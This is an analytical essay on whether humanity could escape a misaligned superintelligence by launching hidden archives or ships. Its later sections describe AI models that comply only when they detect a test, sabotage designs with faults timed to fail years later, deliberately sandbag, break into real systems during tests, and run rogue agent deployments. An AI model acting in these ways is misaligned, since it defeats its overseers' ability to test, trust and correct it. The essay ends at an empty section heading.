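A seed could disappear from the Earth's view long before it was out of reach. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance light can still travel as a budget, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years. A voyage over a distance R at speed v, as a fraction of c, uses up R/v of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses another R. The greatest distance at which they can exchange n messages, counting each direction separately, is therefore:

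Rₙ = vRₘₐₓ/(1 + vn)

Settlers who travel at almost the speed of light can tell the Earth that they have arrived only if they settle within about 8.3 billion light years of it. If they travel at 0.5c, the limit is 5.5 billion light years. No signal they send after settling beyond the limit will ever reach the Earth. For a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light, seven eighths of the space it eventually settles lies beyond the limit. At 0.26c, about half does.

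Nearby galaxies stay in contact for much longer. Olson calculates that settlers in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before the expansion cut them off. Settlers in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange around 70.

If a seed settled beyond the signalling limit, an AI on Earth could never see the settlement. But the AI might have watched the seed leave, and probes it had sent to galaxies in between could see the settlement and attack it. Nothing the settlers did there could ever affect the Earth.

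The signalling limit matters if the AI cares only about what happens on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even such an AI would want resources from distant galaxies, to improve its calculations and defend its home. Olson replies that resources beyond the limit would be worthless to it, because neither they nor the results of any calculation could get back to Earth. The AI would also have no reason to chase a seed that far. But Olson expects colonization to continue indefinitely if each new colony has its own reasons to settle the next galaxy.

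A seed travelling at almost the speed of light would need about 12 billion years to reach even this more modest refuge at the signalling limit, and one at 0.5c would need about 19 billion (estimates based on Ord's and Olson's figures). Either seed would have to avoid interception the whole way.

### If dark energy weakens

The horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which they describe by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is exactly −1 and never changes. Ord explains that a constant value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite horizon, though a more distant one. If w were above −1/3, the acceleration would stop and there would be no limit to the number of galaxies a craft could reach. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets, any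 seed, and even atoms.

A more distant horizon would not make a 30-year head start much more useful. The horizon currently shrinks by one light year per year whatever its size, so the protected shell would still be 30 light years thick, although a shell with a larger radius would contain more galaxies.

Recent measurements suggest that dark energy may be weakening. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggest that the expansion of the universe is still accelerating, but by less and less. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is convinced by the result but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is not. Efstathiou says that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more confident that their interpretation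 is wrong.

*Supernovae Unite* (2026) combines 2,884 exploding stars with galaxy surveys and the afterglow of the Big Bang. It fits a value of w that changes with the scale factor:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

The best fit has w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. If dark energy were constant, a result this far from constant would occur by chance about once in a thousand times, by one standard test, but a Bayesian comparison only weakly favors changing dark energy. If the same formula held in the future, the acceleration would end in about ten billion years, when distances between galaxies had grown by about 80 percent (an estimate from the fitted values). In that case, there would be no reachability horizon. But the formula describes the universe's past and may not hold in the future.

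Some models predict that the universe will collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tested one in which a field similar to the Higgs field produces dark energy. They found a 93.8 percent preference for a future in which the energy of empty space becomes negative, which could make the universe stop expanding and contract. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) cautions that this figure depends on the starting conditions and prior probabilities that the researchers chose. The figure also applies only within that model, so it is not the overall probability of a collapse.

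Predictions of the far future also depend on which data researchers include. *Precision Constraints on New Dark Energy Parametrization from DESI BAO DR2* (2026) predicts a return to slowing expansion only when it includes a particular collection of supernovae. Wang and Mota argue in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) that DESI's evidence for changing dark energy is not robust. Yet they conclude that matter will probably dominate the universe eventually, which would also remove the horizon.

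Without a horizon, both the seed and its pursuer could travel any distance, so a head start would again only delay their meeting. If the universe contracted, expansion would no longer separate them. A permanent escape to the last 30 light years would therefore require dark energy to keep accelerating the expansion for hundreds of billions of years, and people would have to choose the destination before knowing whether it would.

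## Whether the seed can hide

A seed that an AI could easily catch might still survive if the AI did not know where it was. But keeping the launch secret at the time would not be enough, because the AI would later take over people's files, telescopes and tracking stations.

### What the AI would inherit

Even a small mission into deep space leaves design files, orders for parts, test reports, a launch licence and messages between hundreds of people. Most countries that launch spacecraft have agreed to give the United Nations the launch date, basic orbit and general purpose of each one. Ground stations measure a craft's speed and direction by radio, and military satellites that watch for missiles record the heat of large rockets. An AI could learn from these records when the seed left, what it weighed, which way it went and how much fuel it carried.

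A secret project could keep fewer files, but its members would remember what they built, and a superintelligence could question them very persuasively. They would also have to work without AI tools, or an AI might have helped design the seed.

Telescopes also store their images, so an AI could search them years later for a craft that nobody had noticed. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a ten-year survey of the southern sky, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). It will photograph each point about 800 times and send out as many as seven million alerts a night about changes it detects. Rubin would not photograph a seed that left over the northern sky, but other telescopes might.

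People could not be confident of erasing all this. A more realistic aim is to hide where the seed went, even if the AI knows about the launch.

### Launch power

The first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket produced about 0.1 terawatts of power, according to Centauri Dreams' *To Detect a Starship* (2012). Nobody can hide a launch like that, but it lasts only minutes. Rockets now launch to orbit several times a week, so a small seed could at least pass for ordinary cargo.

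A fast seed needs enormous power for years. Bringing 1,000 tonnes to 0.1c takes 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. Spread over ten years, that is:

P = (4.5 × 10²⁰ J)/(3.2 × 10⁸ s) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² watts, or 1.4 terawatts

This is the minimum, because it assumes that the launch wastes no energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts human energy use in 2021 at 19.6 terawatts. At that rate, the launch would take about 7 percent of the world's energy for a decade. A laser sail would need far more, and the laser would stay behind, where an AI could read its aiming data or switch it off.

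By the same formula, accelerating the same 1,000 tonnes to Voyager 1's speed over ten years would take an average of 460 kilowatts, about three million times less. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) describes a 1977 paper that similarly classed slow starships as "innocuous" and fast ones as "energetic".

### Exhaust and braking

Most research on how visible a starship would be comes from people looking for aliens. The best-known estimates are from the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who argued in *Detection Of Extraterrestrial Civilisations Via The Spectral Signature Of Advanced Interstellar Spacecraft* (1996) that a ship would be easier to recognise than a message, because its engine has to obey the laws of physics whatever its builders think. His standard ship weighs a million tonnes and uses 1,500 terawatts, nearly 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The table combines results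 from two Centauri Dreams articles about his work, *To Detect a Starship* and *SETI* (2012).

| Radiation | Source | How far away it could be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays | antimatter engine giving off 10,000 terawatts | not even at 1 light year, where a square metre would catch 7.5 photons a year |
| X-rays | fusion engine | possibly within 1 light year |
| Visible light | antimatter engine with a 120,000-terawatt beam | about 300 light years with the Hubble telescope |
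| Radio waves | magnetic sail slowing a fusion ship from 0.1c | 400 light years with a 6-kilometre antenna in orbit |

*Novel Technosignatures* gives a much longer range for X-rays, roughly 10 to 1,000 light years, so the summaries of Zubrin's work are inconsistent. The type of engine also matters. A bomb-driven ship like Dyson's might produce flashes of X-rays, according to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022). The United States has had satellites watching for nuclear explosions in space since 1963.

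A seed fleeing Earth is harder to hide because the engine pushing it away sends exhaust back towards Earth. Zubrin's antimatter engine shines its light in a cone that extends 30 degrees to each side, and an AI on Earth would be in the middle.

Human seeds would be far dimmer than Zubrin's ships. By a rough estimate, if 1 percent of the 1.4 terawatts escaped as visible light in all directions, a single Rubin exposure could show the ship out to a little over 100 AU. The ship would pass that distance after about seven months, with more than nine years of acceleration still to go. An AI would need better telescopes to watch the rest of the acceleration, but it would already know the ship's direction.

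The exhaust disappears when the engine stops. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) estimates that the exhaust from a fusion engine would glow mainly in the first one to ten kilometres behind the ship. Vidal and colleagues note that a ship might be visible only while it speeds up, slows down or turns, although some astronomers have proposed looking for a longer-lasting trail in the gas between the stars.

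Slowing down makes the seed visible again. A magnetic sail heats the gas in front of it and produces radio waves whose frequency falls as the ship slows, a signal that no natural object is likely to produce. Zubrin calculated that the detection range falls with the square root of the ship's mass, so the same antenna could detect a 10,000-tonne ship at 40 light years. On that scaling, the 850-tonne embryo ship would be detectable at about 12 light years, and even a 110-tonne ship would be detectable as it braked at Proxima Centauri. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that radio waves of such low frequency cannot pass through the solar wind near Earth, so the AI would have to put its antenna in the outer solar system.

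### Heat and scattered radiation

A ship has to keep its crew warm, and all the energy they use ends up as heat. If each of 1,000 people used 10 kilowatts for air, light and growing food, the ship would give off 10 megawatts. The James Webb Space Telescope could detect that much heat only within about 10 AU. The range of a similar telescope would increase roughly in proportion to the width of its mirror. If the ship had travelled for 30 years at Voyager's speed, a mirror about 70 metres wide could detect it. If it had coasted at 0.1c for the same time, it would be three light years away, and the mirror would have to be more than 100 kilometres wide. So between launch and arrival, distance hides a fast ship well. All these figures are rough estimates.

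An archive without power gives off very little heat. At 108 AU, an archive ten metres across would absorb about eight watts of sunlight and settle at 27 degrees above absolute zero. A power source would make it give off much more heat. Each Voyager's plutonium produced about 7,000 watts of heat at launch.

Moving fast through the gas between the stars also warms a seed. By Sandberg's formula, a craft at 0.1c would receive about 14 watts on each square metre of its front. At that speed, the ten-metre archive would give off about a kilowatt, more than 100 times as much as the slow one.

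At very high speeds, a seed would also disturb the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated that radiation bouncing off a passing ship would look like a moving source whose temperature dropped quickly while its brightness rose. They know of no natural object that behaves like this, and the effect does not depend on the ship's engine. It was clear in their examples at 0.95c and 0.99c but much weaker at 0.64c. They had not yet worked out how far away it could be detected. Li (2024) also suggests using the effect to track fast ships in a student dissertation, *Photon Dynamics and Collision Risks in Relativistic Spaceflight*.

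It would be a poor way to track a seed that was leaving. A mirror on the front of a ship multiplies the temperature of the radiation it reflects straight ahead by:

(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)

At 0.99c this raises the temperature of the background radiation from 2.7 degrees above absolute zero to about 540, but at 0.1c only to 3.3. An observer behind the ship would see radiation colder than the background, so an AI would need probes ahead of the seed to see the warmer reflection. At 0.87c the reflection carries less than a thousandth of a watt per square metre, while the gas heats each square metre of the same surface with about 46 kilowatts, so the glow of the hot ship would be much easier to find (estimates from the same physics).

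Two other methods depend on the ship's direction of travel. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada, 2012) proposed looking for light reflected off fast ships, which changes colour with the ship's speed. Radar would work badly on a receding seed. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (Garner, Lakhtakia and colleagues, 2017) found that the peak echo from a departing craft falls to zero as its speed approaches that of light.

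### A cold archive at 108 AU

The easiest seed to hide is a cold archive that leaves at Voyager's speed and transmits nothing. After 30 years it is 108 AU away, and only its faint heat and reflected sunlight could reveal it.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Higher numbers are fainter, and a difference of five means a factor of 100. For an object seen almost fully lit, the magnitude is:

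m = 15.6 − 5 log₁₀(D) − 2.5 log₁₀(p) + 5 log₁₀(rΔ)

Here D is the diameter in kilometres, p is the share of light the object reflects, and r and Δ are its distances from the Sun and the Earth in AU. A ten-metre archive that reflects a tenth of the light has a magnitude of about 48. Rubin Observatory's *Key numbers* gives the limit of a single exposure as 24.7 in red light, so the archive would be about three billion times too faint. Combining ten years of images improves the limit to 27.5, but only for objects that stay still.

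The archive would fade quickly as it moved away, because sunlight weakens on the way out and again on the way back. Each doubling of the distance would make it 16 times fainter. In the best conditions, Rubin could see it out to about 27 million kilometres, and at Voyager's speed the archive would travel that far in less than three weeks. The objects Rubin finds far from the Sun are much larger. *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Gough, 2026) describes a new object beyond Pluto that may be up to 1,500 kilometres wide, or 150,000 times the width of the archive.

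A superintelligence could build a better telescope than Rubin. At 108 AU, the archive would send about one photon of visible light every 80 years to each square metre of mirror. A mirror three kilometres wide would collect around ten an hour, along with many more from the sky's background glow, so it would need two or three days to be sure of detecting the archive. An AI that could cover 10,000 square kilometres with solar collectors to launch a pursuer could presumably build such a mirror. (These are rough estimates too.) The archive is therefore safe only if the AI doesn't know where to point its telescope.

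### A change of course that nobody recorded

The launch records would give the AI a predicted position. To make that prediction wrong, the archive could fire a small engine once it was too far away for anyone to see the burn. A sideways change of one kilometre a second moves it this far in 30 years:

1 km/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s = 9.5 × 10⁸ km, or about 6 AU

At 108 AU, that is an angle of 3.4 degrees. If the AI knew the size of the change but not its direction, it would have to search along a circle of that radius. If the archive could also have made a smaller change, the AI would have to search the whole disc, which covers about 35 square degrees, or nearly 180 times the area of the full Moon.

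Rubin could photograph that area in about four exposures, but it could not see the archive. A powerful telescope normally sees a much smaller patch of sky. With a field of view like that of Webb's main camera, the three-kilometre mirror would need about 13,000 images, and at two or three days each the search would take around 90 years. A hundred such telescopes could finish in one. So the course change would not make the archive impossible to find, but it would make a cheap search expensive. (The search times are rough estimates.)

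An ordinary chemical rocket would need fuel weighing a little over a quarter of the craft's starting mass. The direction of the burn must also be unknown to everyone on Earth, so a device on board could choose it after launch using an unpredictable process such as radioactive decay. The AI could still work out the largest possible change in velocity from the size of the fuel tank.

This trick works much better for slow seeds. A seed travelling at 0.1c that made the same change would also end up 6 AU off course, but seen from three light years away, 6 AU spans only about seven seconds of arc (1/3,600 of a degree each). A single Webb image would cover the whole area. To spread the search over 3.4 degrees, the fast seed would have to change its sideways speed by about 1,800 kilometres a second, more than 100 times Voyager's total speed.

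The builders would also lose track of their archive, and they could never have it transmit its position, because the radio signal could reveal that position to anyone listening.

### Decoys, many seeds and burial

People could also launch decoys, but these make little sense for archives. A 100-gram disc adds almost nothing to the cost of a spacecraft, so every decoy might as well carry a real copy. Decoys would be more useful for protecting a crew, but each would have to match the crewed ship's mass, exhaust and 10 megawatts of heat, so it would cost nearly as much to launch.

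The AI could also attack every ship without finding out which one was real. Launching 1,000 one-kilogram projectiles at 0.5c would take as much energy as the world uses in just over eight days, before losses. Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets in a race where both sides have reached the highest practical speed, with the odds of winning set by the ratio of their resources. If the same applied here, people would have very poor odds against an AI with the resources of the whole solar system.

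Many small archives on separate random courses would do better. If the AI had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of 50 archives, it would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of finding them all. But the chances would not be fully independent, because the AI would use the same telescopes for every search and might find a design flaw that revealed every archive.

Burial would hide a seed from cameras and protect it from radiation. A few metres of rock could replace the 590-tonne water shield around an embryo freezer. The Moon is the easiest place to reach but the best photographed. Its best orbital images have a resolution of half a metre, according to Vidal and colleagues, and show the Apollo landers and even the astronauts' tracks. Maps of other places are much coarser, with a resolution of about 250 metres for Mercury, 400 metres for the dwarf planet Ceres and ten kilometres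 for the moons of Uranus.

Those figures show how little people have photographed so far, and an AI could make better maps. It might also dig up the seed by accident. Mercury would be a bad choice, since an AI might take it apart to build a Dyson swarm. An asteroid might be safer, because more than a million asteroids are over a kilometre wide. But a self-replicating probe that doubled 20 times could make enough copies to inspect each one.

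A seed could also pass for a natural object. Vidal and colleagues suggest that a probe orbiting the Sun and seldom coming near the Earth would look like another near-Earth asteroid. They also cite an argument that one supposed "dark comet", an object whose path gravity alone does not explain, may be the Soviet probe Venera 2. If so, astronomers mistook a spacecraft for a natural object even though nobody had disguised it. But an AI with the launch records could check for such mistakes.

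### Stopping or staying dark

A seed that stays hidden on the way may still be found once it stops at a star. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that a civilisation could explore the disc of the galaxy in 50 million to a billion years, even at speeds well below that of light. A ship travelling at 0.1c could cross the disc in about a million years. If an AI sent probes to every star, it would find the settlers without having tracked them, and the probes would reach the nearest stars first.

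From a distance, a small settlement would be hard to notice next to its star. If it used as much energy as humanity does now, its heat would equal roughly 3 parts in 100 billion of Proxima Centauri's output. But a probe in the same planetary system could look at each planet separately, and radio signals or city lights would make the settlement easier to find.

Interstellar space has nothing in particular to attract a probe, but also very little to live on. At one light year from the Sun, a square kilometre of perfect solar panels would collect about a third of a watt. A fusion reactor could supply the crew's 10 megawatts, using about a tonne of fuel in 1,000 years if no energy were wasted. Comets far from the Sun could supply ice and some other materials. According to Vidal and colleagues, the clouds of comets around neighbouring stars almost touch, so there may be hiding places most of the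 way between them.

Heat from a reactor buried in a comet would still reach the surface. Ten megawatts would keep the surface of a comet ten kilometres wide at about 27 degrees above absolute zero, which is too warm for a natural comet so far from any star. If the settlers doubled their energy use every 50 years, they would be using 10 terawatts after 1,000 years, about half of what humanity uses today. To stay hidden, they would have to keep their numbers and industry small for as long as the AI was a danger. A permanent population of 1,000 would also be far below the 10,000 to 40,000 people Smith thought a colony needed.

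### Which payloads could hide

Sandberg suggests that the weaker side should launch early and in secret, which is better advice for archives than for people. He concludes that the richer group wins "unless it is surprised", but an AI that took over later could study the launch records for centuries. The surprise therefore has to come from something those records do not contain, such as a random change of course. Launching early does help a slow archive, because with a 60-year head start instead of 30, it would be twice as far away and 16 times fainter in reflected light.

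| Payload | How long it could hide | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Archive at Voyager's speed | possibly for good, after a random change of course | nobody else is likely to find it either |
| Frozen embryos or switched-off digital minds at the same speed | until their machines start work | no one is alive in the meantime, and radiation damage builds up |
| 1,000 people at Voyager's speed | from today's telescopes, once it is more than about 10 AU away; from a 70-metre infrared telescope, only after about 30 years | no radio contact, and almost no growth |
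| 1,000 tonnes at 0.1c | mainly while coasting | it must not brake or settle |

Without its large marker, Turchin and Denkenberger's lunar archive would be harder for an AI to find but would have almost no chance of restarting humanity. Embryos or stored minds would not need a finder if they carried their own machinery and a timer, but the machinery would have to survive the wait and then start up somewhere with energy and raw material. Waiting would help only if the AI had disappeared or lost interest by then. The seed could listen for radio signals without revealing its position, but silence might only mean that the AI had stopped using radio.

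## Keeping the danger from travelling with the seed

A misaligned AI already on board a seed would not need to chase it. The AI might also reach settlers by radio, and their descendants could independently build a new superintelligence.

### Whether an AI on one planet endangers the others

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord says that how far settling other planets would protect humanity depends on whether disasters on different planets are correlated, meaning that a disaster on one makes a disaster on the others more likely. He thinks disease, war and tyranny would be somewhat correlated. He calls the risks from misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached, "almost completely correlated: if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all" (quoted in Rendall 2024, *Space settlement and the time of perils*).

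Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover that kills everyone on Earth, and a 95 percent chance that such a takeover also kills everyone in all ten space settlements. The settlements then cut the chance of extinction only from 20 to 19 percent. If each settlement instead had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 65 percent of the time, and the chance of extinction would fall to 7 percent.

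Rendall accepts Ord's claim for vacuum collapse but not for AI. An AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlers would not want to listen. They might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or explicitly to preserve humanity, and cut off contact. Rendall admits that this isolation would be imperfect. Twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking settlers into tuning in. But with enough settlements, only a minority would have to keep the AI out.

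Rendall suggests two ways a settlement might manage this. It could use a superintelligence of its own to block the signals, or it could lose or give up modern technology, which would leave an incoming AI with nothing to run on. The first option requires a superintelligence the settlers can trust. The second would be fatal on Mars, where people need machines to breathe. Kai Williams, who commented on the essay, doubts that people could live on any other planet without technology at least as good as today's.

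Another commenter, titotal, objected that an AI wanting to kill the settlers would not need a receiver, because a killer probe is far easier to send than a human colony. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to attack hermit settlements elsewhere in the solar system. Settlers might also have the advantage in defending themselves, since they could see an attack coming from so far away. But titotal pointed out that settlements would be more fragile than the Earth, and that spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. titotal also asked why an AI would bother to kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. One answer is that it might want every available resource for computing, which would also be a reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

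Rendall's reply refutes Ord's claim only if the AI spreads solely by signal. titotal has the better case about a physical attack. Rendall notes that most scholars of war who find the concept of an offence-defence balance useful think it tends to favour the defender. But they study states on Earth, whose technology is much more evenly matched than that of a few thousand settlers and an AI with the Earth's entire industry.

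Neither of them settles whether a misaligned AI would want to hunt down survivors. titotal thinks it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would pursue tiny remnants of humanity, which also counts against Ord's "almost completely". But an AI that ignored remnants might leave some people alive on Earth too.

A ship between the stars could cut off contact more easily than a colony on Mars, which needs supplies. It would have to stop listening as well as transmitting, so its passengers would get no medical advice or warnings from Earth and no word on whether the danger had passed. A meter that recorded only the strength of Earth's radio noise, with no connection to the ship's computers, would let in very little information that an AI could exploit, but the passengers would also learn very little from it.

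### Garrett's case for several planets

The astronomer Michael Garrett is more optimistic than Ord about settlement as protection from AI. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligence destroys most civilisations before they can settle other planets, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of any. On optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life arises, he estimates the number of civilisations sending radio signals in our galaxy at any one time as:

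N ≈ 0.01 × L

L is the number of years for which a typical civilisation sends signals. If AI ends most civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two are sending signals at any time. This is consistent with our not having detected any, but it is not evidence that AI is the reason, since life could be rare.

Garrett argues that the threat becomes less severe once people and AI no longer share the same limited space. If one planet fell to a misaligned AI, people on other planets might survive and learn from the failure. He also suggests that researchers could study advanced AI at distant outposts without immediately risking everyone.

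The argument works best for disasters that stay on one planet. A self-sufficient colony on Mars could survive two of Garrett's examples, a nuclear war started by AI weapons and an engineered virus released by an AI. It is much less clear that the colony would survive if the AI was still operating afterwards. Garrett writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. His test beds have a similar weakness, because a superintelligence confined to an outpost would still be within radio range of everyone else.

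The settlers would probably also depend on AI. Garrett expects superintelligence within a few decades but a self-sustaining settlement only after many decades, possibly centuries, and he thinks AI will probably be a key tool for building one. A settlement that relies on AI for air, food and repairs is exposed to that AI's risks. People could lose control without any attack, as machines took over more of the work and then more of the decisions.

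A small group with shared values might resist this more easily than billions of people, since fewer people would have to agree. AI might also help them build the settlement sooner, while people still controlled the necessary resources. But a settlement with very few workers would have even more reason than Earth to hand jobs over to machines.

### An AI that runs the ship

In 1988, a writer named Albrecht warned that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). Children on an embryo ship would start life as passengers. At 0.1c, the AI would fly the ship for 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri and then raise the children for about 20 more, and nobody could correct it. Hein and Baxter think the AI would have to be capable enough to do original science. The builders would need to know before launch how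 such an AI would behave on its own for six decades.

Testing its behaviour cannot tell them for certain. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats an AI's real aims as a hypothesis, θ, that evaluators try to identify from test results, D. Two different sets of aims, θ and θ′, are impossible to tell apart if they make every possible result equally likely:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D

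Santos-Grueiro proves that an AI can meet this condition and still behave differently outside the tests if it is flexible enough and can pick up some clue that it is being tested, even one that isn't completely reliable. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and it behaved differently when an equivalent prompt did not. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The tests are still useful for finding faults, but ruling out hidden aims would require information from inside the model.

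A real voyage would be full of clues that the testing was over, such as growing radio delays and actual children. The builders could fake these in rehearsals, but an AI that had flown thousands of simulated voyages might then mistake the real one for another simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

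These cases were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious. Nobody could read that many by hand, so people already rely on one AI to check another.

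Anthropic's assessments of the risk from its own models have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at the company "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that nobody has noticed, but it lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

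METR reviewed that assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

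These reasons for reassurance would not apply to a starship. An AI that can build a habitat on an unknown planet and raise children there lacks the limits METR relied on. Anthropic's safeguards also include monitoring, restricted computer environments and reviews of the code its models write, all of which need trustworthy overseers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones, one of which the ship would need.

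Even an AI that almost always did what its builders wanted might not be safe enough. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks it about 80 percent likely that early superintelligences will behave reasonably on the vast majority of inputs if today's models already do, but puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10 percent because of the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the discussion, thinks AIs with consistently unintended goals account for most of the danger.

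On a long voyage, rare failures would add up. If the ship's AI made one important decision an hour for 62 years, it would make about 540,000. If each decision independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of serious misbehaviour, the chance of at least one case would be about 42 percent. An AI on Earth could also make rare failures much more likely. If it had a copy of the ship's AI, it could search for messages that made the copy misbehave and send them to the ship, as long as the ship's AI or someone on board was still listening.

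The simplest safeguard is to send adults and let them run the ship with ordinary software. A ship carrying a hundred adults and frozen embryos would need about 12 times as much energy to launch as one without adults, but the adults could switch a machine off.

A ship without adults could carry three AIs and act only when two of them agreed. If each needed its own computer of the size Hein estimated, the two extra computers would add 520 tonnes and make the embryo ship about 60 percent heavier. The AIs would need different designs and different training, or the same flaw might affect all three. The builders could also prevent the AIs from learning after launch, so that they stayed the systems the builders had tested. But then they might not cope with a planet nobody had seen.

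### Ships that AI helps to build

Leaving AI off the ship does not help if a misaligned AI designed the ship. The AI could secretly sabotage it by slightly weakening a seal, or by writing software that uses the flight computer's clock to fail on a certain date. A fault set for year 30 would not show up in a five-year test. If the water system then failed, the crew might blame bad luck.

Anthropic assesses a related danger called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. It concludes that its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe, at least when the misalignment behind it is known to the company or appears only in certain situations. An AI company can also correct bad work that it discovers later, whereas a ship's builders have to find it before launch.

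METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. If rogue agents might go unnoticed inside the companies that made them, a space agency would struggle to be sure that its design software contained none.

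The builders could use only older AI models that people have already studied closely, and have engineers check everything those models produce. This fits Hubinger's view that the worry is mostly about future models. The builders could also keep the critical systems simple. A mechanical valve that an engineer can take apart is easier to trust than a million lines of software, although it might be heavier and need more attention from the crew. But without help from newer models, people might not be able to build a fast ship.

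Checking also takes time, and a takeover could happen before it is finished. If checking delayed the launch by five years, a yearly takeover risk of 1 percent would leave a 95 percent chance of still being able to leave. With a yearly risk of 20 percent, that chance would fall to 33 percent, and the checks would have to triple the ship's chance of success after launch to justify the delay. A slow archive avoids most of this problem because engineers can build one without AI and inspect every part.

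### Settlers who build another superintelligence

Settlers who escaped the superintelligence would have the same reasons to build powerful AI as people on Earth did, and perhaps stronger ones, since they would be short of doctors, engineers and workers. They could ban it, but the ban would have to last. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would break the ban and build a new superintelligence, this would be more likely than not to happen within 700 years. To keep the risk below 10 percent over 1,000 years, the settlers would have to keep the yearly chance to about 1 in 9,500.

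Founding more settlements helps only if a superintelligence in one cannot destroy the rest. Suppose that there are ten, each with a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned superintelligence over that period. If each AI destroyed only its own settlement, at least one of the ten would almost certainly survive. If any one of them could destroy all ten, the chance that humanity survived would be only 35 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single settlement by itself. (The numbers are again invented, but they show why Ord's claim matters long after launch.)

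JordanStone, who commented on Rendall's essay, assumes that the most powerful weapons will always beat the best defences and that nobody can govern colonies that are light years apart. On those assumptions, each new colony makes it more likely that one of them will create something that kills everyone in the galaxy. The proposed remedy is to have independent AI systems watch every colony and destroy any dangerous technology they find. JordanStone calls this possibly the best option but admits that it could turn into tyranny. The remedy would also require settlers to trust the AIs completely, which is what the people who launched a seed were trying to avoid.

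The founders could instead send a fixed supply of advanced chips, without the knowledge or machinery needed to make more. By Hein's figures, a tonne of computers would have about a fortieth of the power of a human brain, which should be plenty for running life support. Better software might still get dangerous abilities out of the same hardware. The supply would also run out eventually, and cosmic rays would damage the spares, so the settlers would have to learn to make chips or live without them. A warning about what happened on Earth might persuade them to keep the ban, but a detailed account of how people built the AI would also help anyone who wanted to try again.

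Such a ban would be especially difficult for an embryo ship. An AI would raise and teach the first generation and be their only source of history, so the ban would have to exempt it or require them to shut it down. If they shut it down too early, they would lose its knowledge of how to keep the settlement running.

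## How a misaligned AI might respond to a launch

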